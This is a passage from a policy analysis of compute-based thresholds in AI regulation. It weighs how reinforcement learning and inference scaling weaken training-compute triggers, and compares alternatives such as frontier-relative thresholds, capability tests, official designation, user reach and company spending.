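The Phi-4 figure shows how little can be enough. Microsoft trained the model for 90 steps, each with 64 problems and eight attempts at every problem. At an assumed 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is about 460 million tokens, and the model has 14 billion parameters:

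6 × (14 × 10^9) × (4.6 × 10^8) ≈ 4 × 10^19 FLOP

But Microsoft had first trained it on reasoning that OpenAI's o3-mini had generated, and NVIDIA used text from DeepSeek-R1 in the same way. Both models therefore benefited from reinforcement learning that another company had done.

Grok 4 is at the other extreme. If half of its estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP went to reinforcement learning, that stage took 2.5 × 10^26. But the chart may have compared chip time instead of operations. Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% for pre-training. At the midpoints, reinforcement learning performs half as many operations as pre-training in the same chip time, so it would be a third of the total, or 1.7 × 10^26. Either figure would put reinforcement learning alone above the American threshold.

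No comparable figures exist for the leading closed models of 2026. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that laboratories were "laser focused" on scaling compute for reinforcement learning. Research on small models suggests that pre-training will still take the larger share. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% of total compute for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. The theoretical study *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) also gives pre-training the largest share, but in its model the best share for reinforcement learning rises and then falls as the budget grows. Neither result can safely be applied to a model like Astra.

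### Why the total predicts capability less well

The first operations of reinforcement learning improve a model much more than later ones do. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, estimates the difference in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), using charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3. The charts plot scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, against compute. Increasing o1's reinforcement learning a hundredfold raised its score from about 33% to 66%. Across both models, a ten-thousandfold increase raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

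On this pattern, each tenfold increase adds roughly the same number of points until the score gets close to 100%. What it adds to the legal total depends on where the developer starts:

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pre-training | Total training compute (pre-training = 1) | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 9% |
| 100% | 2 | 82% |
| 1,000% | 11 | 450% |

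Moving from the first row to the second makes a model much better, but a regulator watching total compute would hardly notice. Moving from the third row to the fourth brings a similar gain but multiplies the total by 5.5, which could take a model from below the European threshold to well above it. The total therefore understates the gains from early reinforcement learning and overstates the later ones. Counting every operation doesn't solve this, because each one counts equally, however much it improves the model.

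Ord's numbers are rough. OpenAI removed the compute figures from the axis of the o1 chart, so he had to infer the scale, and AIME tests only one kind of ability. Better methods could also mean that later reinforcement learning needs less compute than he expects.

Two developers can also get different results from the same amount of reinforcement learning compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) lists four ways to use it: a larger model, longer training, more attempts at each problem, or a better judge of the attempts. Wilhelm recommends that researchers report how they divided their compute as well as the total. The explanation that developers send the Commission with their total may or may not include this breakdown.

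Erben and colleagues cite an improvement from fine-tuning that took even less compute. Researchers raised a small model's score on a test of school mathematics from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. That increase in compute would fall within the Commission's 30% margin of error.

### More compute for each answer

In another experiment in the o1 announcement, OpenAI kept the model the same and varied how much inference compute it used on each AIME problem. By Ord's reading, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. He finds similar gains for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of AIME, and for several OpenAI models on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1.

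AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, is an older and more extreme case. It was rated 5,185 when it searched through possible continuations before each move. Without the search, the same trained network was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. A gap of more than 2,000 points means the weaker version would almost never win a game against the stronger one. Both versions have the same training compute, so measuring it would not distinguish them.

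Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, applies this to the legal thresholds. He suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much inference compute. That is near the middle of his cited range, where ten times more inference is worth three to ten times more pre-training. His other article uses a more cautious rule, that 1,000 times more inference is worth 100 times more training. By that rule, the model would perform like one trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is still above both thresholds.

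A developer could use this to avoid regulation. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, worry that some companies will stop training just below a threshold and release a worse model as a result. With inference scaling, the model need not stay worse. By the cautious rule, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 by using about 37 times as much compute per answer:

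(10^26 ÷ 9 × 10^24)^1.5 ≈ 37

Multiplying the cost of every answer by 37 would be far too expensive for a company with millions of users, but would add little for someone who needs only a few good answers. At two operations for each of DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters, an answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 7.4 × 10^14 FLOP. On an H100 at 10% utilisation and $2 an hour, 100 times that much compute costs about 40 cents. Using 10,000 times as much costs around $40, whereas training a model at 10^26 FLOP costs $140 million.

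More inference doesn't always help, though. Ord says that performance often levels off after inference compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude, and that getting past this plateau takes substantial research. The gains are largest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. A model looking for flaws in software, for example, can test thousands of ideas and keep the one that works. But a model can't check its advice on a biological weapon without a laboratory, so the AIME results probably overstate how much extra inference would help there.

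### What Ord thinks this means for governance

Ord first set out his argument in February 2025, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. The consequences depend on whether companies spend the extra inference compute on serving users or on training the next model.

If the extra compute goes to serving users, a new model will spread more slowly. A company that needs 100 times as much compute per task can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers, which would give governments some time to study them. Stealing a model's weights would also be less useful to a thief who wanted to offer the model to many users, though not to one who wanted answers to only a few dangerous questions.

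Monitoring hardware would become less useful too. Training works best with all the chips in one place, but a company can serve users from many smaller sites. It could therefore provide a great deal of inference without owning a cluster anywhere near the 10^20 operations per second at which Executive Order 14110 required a report.

The threshold works better if companies use the extra inference for training. A developer can have a model work on problems at length, train a new version to reach the same answers quickly, and repeat. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero this way. Erben and colleagues calculate that generating one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and learning from it about 10^11, so inference was more than 99% of the compute. They would count all of this compute toward the threshold. But they consider inference after release outside the scope of a threshold aimed at developers, because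 mostly other people decide how much to use.

Ord worries that a laboratory using this second route could keep a model off the EU market and go on improving it internally without outsiders knowing how capable it had become. He isn't sure the method will work for language models, and as of October 2025 he had not seen a laboratory use it successfully on them.

Ord does not recommend abandoning compute thresholds. He wants regulators to evaluate models as they perform with a realistic inference budget, and notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already tells developers to take inference into account. That helps with models above the threshold, but developers have no duty to test models below it. He also considers adding a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, for models post-trained to use a lot of inference. It would cover DeepSeek-R1, but by 2026 it would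 also cover a great many ordinary models, because most developers now train their models to reason.

### Which reply does the evidence support?

One reply to these worries is that large models gain the most from both methods. Erben and colleagues report that the best models still seem to need extensive pre-training for post-training to work well, and that small models tuned to reason are less flexible across subjects than larger ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that larger models became the best choice as the total compute budget grew, even when the researchers could use it for reinforcement learning instead. That result is reasonable evidence, but it comes from models with at most 680 million parameters.

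Large models can also use extra inference. Infobae reports that when Astra handles a difficult task, a main agent proposes an approach and other agents test alternatives in parallel. OpenAI has added inference scaling to what is probably its largest training run, so a smaller developer using the same technique would not automatically catch up.

The other reply is that frontier developers exceed 10^26 FLOP anyway. This was doubtful in 2025, because GPT-5 was so close to the threshold that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether it was above or below. The evidence from 2026 is stronger. Astra was probably several times above the threshold, and Infobae reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects OpenAI to use 400,000 chips for its next model. OpenAI has also committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing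 the AI Chip Users explorer*. The fall in training compute between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 now looks temporary.

However, this conclusion depends heavily on one company and on press reports about its hardware. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores 166 on Epoch AI's capability index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but Fable leads 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. Anthropic has not published Fable's training compute either. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Fable took more compute than Astra or much less, so they can't judge how well total training compute still tracks capability.

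Both replies concern the most capable models, not a model below the threshold that someone runs on a large inference budget. For models like this, inference scaling shortens the warning a threshold gives. By Ord's cautious rule, 100 times more inference is worth about 22 times more training. The earlier estimate was that an ability requiring Grok 4's level of compute would take 26 months to become possible below the European threshold. For a developer willing to pay for 100 times more inference, that would shrink to less than six months, provided the smaller model's performance had not already levelled off.

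## Would another kind of trigger work better?

Instead of setting a fixed compute threshold, a law can select AI developers by using a threshold that moves with the largest training run, a test of what the model can do, a case-by-case decision by officials, or the size of the company. An ideal trigger would let developers know before training whether the law applied to them, let outsiders check the answer, follow risk closely, and stay current without amendment, but no trigger does all four.

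| Trigger | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Does it follow risk? | Does it stay current? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Yes | Partly | Roughly | No |
| Share of the largest run | Mostly | Only if the leader discloses its total | Only relative to rivals | Yes |
| Capability test | No | Yes, if the test is public | Most directly | Mostly, but tests wear out |
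| Designation by officials | No | Partly | As well as the officials judge it | Yes |
| Number of users | No | Partly | For harms that grow with use | Mostly |
| Company spending | Yes | Partly, from accounts | Weakly | Partly |

### A share of the largest run

A frontier-relative threshold covers every model trained with more than a set fraction of the largest model's compute, so it rises whenever somebody trains a larger model. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, describe a version that a regulator could reset every three months. At each reset, the regulator identifies the largest existing model, and the rule covers any model trained in the next three months with more than a tenth of that model's compute.

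They forecast how many new models such a rule would cover each year from 2025 to 2028, using three different distances.

| Distance from the largest run | Compute needed, as a share of that run | Median new models a year | 90% range across the four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 orders of magnitude | 32% | 6 to 8 | 2 to 17 |
| 1 order of magnitude | 10% | 14 to 16 | 6 to 35 |
| 1.5 orders of magnitude | 3% | 20 to 24 | 11 to 55 |

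A regulator could plan its staffing around 15 models a year. Under the fixed European threshold, the same forecast implies 22 new models in 2025 and 48 in 2028.

However, the median stays steady mostly because the method's assumptions don't change between 2025 and 2028. Kumar and Manning assume that about 90% of training compute goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and that the largest takes 5% to 50%, with a midpoint of about 16%. At that midpoint, the other models in the group share 74% of the compute, or 4.6 times as much as the largest run. If they average a third of its size, there are 14 of them, or 15 models including the largest. If one company's run took half of all training compute, the same calculation would give about three models.

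The actual number of models within a factor of ten of the largest has varied more. Kumar and Manning count 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Epoch AI's estimates put at least 7 models in that range by August 2025, including one that Meta was still training. The forecast for the whole year starts at 7.

At the start of 2025, the largest known model was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, trained with about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest model's compute would have been 5 × 10^24. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, was well above it. In February, xAI released Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, which would have raised the threshold to 4.6 × 10^25. Llama 3.1 would then have fallen below the threshold, although Meta had not changed the model and anyone could still download it. If the threshold were reset every three months, Llama 3.1 would have fallen below it in April instead.

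The main weakness of a frontier-relative threshold is that a developer's duties for a model can end merely because a rival trained a larger one, as under the moving-frontier reading of the AI Act. Kumar and Manning note that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being close to the frontier. A relative threshold suits a government that mainly wants to study new abilities, but not one that wants to supervise every dangerous model.

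If a law kept models in the category once they had entered it, its duties would still apply to Llama 3.1 in May 2025, but not to a new model trained that month with the same compute. The new model would probably be more capable, because training methods had improved.

Developers could usually tell whether a model would exceed the threshold, since they can estimate their own compute and look up the current figure. But the threshold can change during a long training run, and Grok 3 alone would have raised it ninefold. The law would have to specify whether the threshold on the first or last day of training applies.

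The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run. Press reports about GPT-6 Astra's hardware are consistent with anything from 2.6 × 10^26 to 7 × 10^26 FLOP. Astra would have raised the threshold from 5 × 10^25, a tenth of Grok 4's compute, to 7 × 10^25 at the higher figure, but left it unchanged at the lower one. OpenAI could tell the regulator the total in confidence, but unless the regulator rounded the published threshold, anyone could multiply it by ten to get the exact total.

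### Testing what a model can do

A capability trigger applies to any model that performs well enough on a test, however much compute it took to train. GPT-5, for example, scores higher than Grok 4 on Ho and colleagues' capability scale despite its smaller training run. A capability threshold set between their scores would therefore cover GPT-5 but not Grok 4, the reverse of what a compute threshold of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would do.

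A test of a specific danger could follow risk more closely still. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 uses this approach for cyber operations. Under section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), several agencies must develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber abilities. The Director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides what level makes a model a "covered frontier model". The agencies must also design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

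- ask the government whether a model under development meets the definition
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The order says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release.

A developer can ask for an answer during development, before release but too late to decide whether to start. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, add that dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. They also argue that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to detect them. One purpose of regulation is to gather that evidence, so a law that applies only once a danger is clear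 would come too late to help.

The bigger problem with the American benchmark is secrecy. The order does not define "covered frontier model", as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had finished the framework on 3 August but had not disclosed the document, the metrics or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. According to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, people familiar with the plans told Politico that the vetting would focus on American developers' top products and exempt cheaper software. If so, the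 framework would leave out Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1, whatever their cyber abilities.

A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to pass or fail them, and a published list of hacking problems could help attackers. The government could keep the questions secret and still publish the threshold. De Mooy (2026) observes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export rules have long done something similar, specifying the encryption key length or processor speed at which controls begin while the government's assessment methods stay classified.

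Ball, who joined the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy after writing the Carnegie paper, bet that officials had another motive for classifying the process, which was to hide that they would not agree on a threshold better than 10^26 FLOP. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier* reproduces his remark. Nobody outside the government can check whether he is right without seeing the benchmark.

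In June 2026 a capability trigger operated without published criteria. The government acted on a capability that worried it, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have looked up the threshold beforehand. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration. De Mooy says the shutdown lasted 19 days. Later that month OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The think tank argues that such pressure makes the framework voluntary in name only.

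Because the benchmark covers only hacking, it could also miss a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens. *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), supported the focus on cyber but proposed adding chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive dangers. Each addition would need its own test and experts. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short to find the risks.

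A capability threshold needs fewer updates than a compute threshold, because a dangerous ability is just as dangerous when a more efficient algorithm produces it with less compute. But capability tests still become less useful as their questions leak into training data and models start to score near 100%. Results also depend on the tester's inference budget. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a "dynamic definition" of frontier models based on relevant capabilities. That would give technical staff the job of updating the definition, which would still take work.

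### Letting officials decide

The EU AI Act already has a second route into its systemic-risk category. Article 51(1)(b) lets the European Commission designate models individually, and under *Recital 111* such models should have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of models above the threshold.

The Commission must consider all the criteria in Annex XIII, which include a model's size, training data, training compute, number of users, the kinds of input and output it handles, benchmark results and autonomy. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU's internal market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. Reaching that number does not by itself put a model in the systemic-risk category, because market impact is only one factor in the decision.

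Officials who can weigh all these things can probably judge a model's risk better than they could from any single number. For example, they could designate GLM-5 because it repairs software about as well as Claude Opus 4, without also designating every other model trained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP. They can also respond to a new training method without waiting for lawmakers to amend the threshold.

Designation is less predictable than a compute threshold. A developer whose model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP cannot calculate in advance whether the Commission will designate it, and two reasonable officials could weigh the same criteria differently. Each case also takes staff time, and the Commission needs evidence about a model whose developer may have no duty to report anything. Designation therefore works better as a backstop for a few unusual models than as the main trigger.

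The number of users, one of the Annex XIII criteria, might be definite enough to become a trigger of its own. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), one of six external studies in a set from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (European Commission, 2025), proposes such a trigger. It defines a model's reach as the number of people who directly interact with it, whether through apps or through APIs, the connections that other companies' software uses. Developers above certain reporting thresholds would submit their figures, and the regulator would then calibrate the trigger.

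Reach, the number of people who use a model, matters most for harms that grow with use. If a chatbot gives slightly biased advice, the total harm depends much more on whether a thousand or a hundred million people ask it than on how advanced it is. A compute threshold can miss a widely used model that took little compute to train. The study therefore presents reach as a complement to compute and capability tests.

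A trigger based on the number of users would do little against rare but catastrophic misuse, which takes only one user. GPT-5.6, for instance, had very few users during its limited preview, although the government was worried enough to ask for the restriction. Users of downloadable models are also hard to count, because they can run the models on their own machines. Counting only the people who interact with a model also leaves out those it affects indirectly. If a recruiter uses a model to screen 5,000 applicants, only the recruiter is counted.

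### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers as companies instead of regulating individual models. The trigger could be a company's annual spending on AI research and development or on compute. The state laws that use revenue tests apply them only after a developer crosses 10^26 FLOP, but under this proposal spending alone would trigger regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that American law already regulates banks and insurers as institutions, partly because their products change quickly.

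Ball and Ramakrishnan's best evidence is OpenAI's small reasoning models. OpenAI released o1-mini alongside o1 in September 2024, and it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Within months, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't think training either model is likely to have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. A law aimed at the company would have covered both models, along with everything else OpenAI was developing.

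A company trigger also avoids some awkward questions about counting compute, since the answers wouldn't affect whether the law applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether repeated work should count twice when a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier save. They also ask how a law should treat models that keep learning from users after release, since counting all the compute used to run them would put almost any popular model above the threshold. In their hardest case, a large model discovers a much more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. Should the duties that applied to the old model also apply to the new one?

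Some dangers also come from the company more than from any model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention the handling of secret algorithms and the risk that an insider sabotages safety systems. A developer can have either problem before it starts its next large training run.

Companies usually know last year's spending before they begin a new project, so they would know early whether they are covered. Outsiders would find this harder to check, since a private company may not publish accounts. A large technology company would have to decide how much of its research budget counts as AI, and lawmakers would need rules for subsidiaries and joint ventures. Auditors have more experience with ordinary accounting problems like these than with counting FLOP.

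ARI supports a threshold in dollars for similar reasons. In its letter, ARI argues that frontier capabilities increasingly come from scaffolding (the software and tools built around a model) and from the compute used to run the model, and that spending reflects this investment better than compute metrics alone. It adds that a spending threshold would exempt small developers.

That protection is also the trigger's main weakness, because a small company can do more each year for the same money. A start-up that spends $50 million a year would stay below a $1 billion threshold even if it could eventually use that budget to develop an ability that once cost ten times as much. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training would have cost around $5 million at the rental prices assumed earlier. DeepSeek spent more than that on staff and experiments, but a $1 billion trigger could well have missed the company. A spending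 threshold can also be too broad, because a carmaker may spend billions on self-driving software that poses none of the risks these laws are about.

The simplest company trigger is a list of names. The White House accord of September 2026 applies to the companies that signed it, whatever models they train. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met officials on 3 December. They agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety. It is clear which companies the accord covers, but a new developer is covered only if it chooses to sign. Microsoft was not among the six, although the Center for American Progress counts it among the American companies developing frontier models.

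Officials were also considering a self-regulatory organisation, a body whose rules would legally bind its members. In the version Lawfare describes, all frontier AI developers would have to follow its rules. The government would still have to define "frontier developer", so it would again have to choose between compute, spending and capability.

### Combining triggers

A law that combines two triggers covers fewer models than either trigger would alone if a model has to meet both, and more if meeting one is enough. Much of the advice to "complement" compute with other measures doesn't specify which of these is meant, although the choice determines which of compute's two failures the combination would fix.

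Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models, or with user numbers to catch the most widely used. The first pairing fits their idea of using compute as an initial filter, followed by tests. De Mooy proposes a similar arrangement for Executive Order 14409. Officials would publish a compute or capability screen so that developers knew whether they faced review, and would update it as the technology changed. The detailed tests would remain classified.

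The second stage would end close supervision of models that are no longer important. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is still above the European threshold, although many newer models have overtaken it. A test could show that it no longer needs this supervision, provided the regulator judged its abilities and not just its rank. But the second stage can't catch a model that the first stage has already excluded. DeepSeek-R1 took about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, including its reinforcement learning, so it would not have been tested under either the European or the American threshold.

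The table applies the triggers to some models from 2025 and 2026 as if each trigger had been in force throughout both years. The $1 billion spending threshold is a round figure chosen for illustration, and many of the compute totals are third-party estimates.

| Trigger | Would have caught | Would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | Grok 3, Grok 4, probably GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5, probably o3-mini |
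| A tenth of the largest known run | The same three, GPT-4.5, GPT-5, probably Claude Opus 4 | DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5 |
| Classified cyber benchmark | Probably Mythos and Fable | Any model whose developer declines to take part |
| EU designation | Potentially any model offered in Europe | Any model the Commission has not examined |
| Number of users | Models behind the most popular chatbots | GPT-5.6 during its limited preview |
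| $1 billion a year spent on AI | OpenAI's models, including o3-mini, and probably those of Anthropic and xAI | Possibly DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-5 |
| 10^25 FLOP, then a capability test | GPT-5, Grok 4, probably GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-R1, probably GLM-5 |
| 10^24 FLOP, then a capability test | Also GLM-5, and DeepSeek-R1 if the test was strict enough | Capable models trained with even less compute |

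DeepSeek-R1 would have just missed the frontier-relative threshold, which is a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, that threshold would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A month later, Grok 3 would have raised it far above R1's training compute.

Lowering the first filter to 10^24 FLOP catches more of the capable small models, but it also brings in Qwen3-8B and many others. This lower threshold would be unreasonable if every developer it covered had to carry out a full risk assessment. It would be easier to defend if developers at first had only to run a few public benchmarks and report the scores, which costs little compared with training. The regulator could then limit expensive tests for biological or cyber dangers to models that scored unusually well. Developers would have some incentive to score badly, so the regulator would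 need to rerun a few of the benchmarks itself.

Another option is to cover the largest developers as companies and let officials designate individual models from everyone else. This would have covered o3-mini automatically and let regulators designate DeepSeek-R1. It would also give regulators early access to the companies most likely to develop a new ability first. Regulators would have had no advance notice of R1, though, because DeepSeek published the weights on the day it announced the model. Any designation would have come after people had begun to download it.
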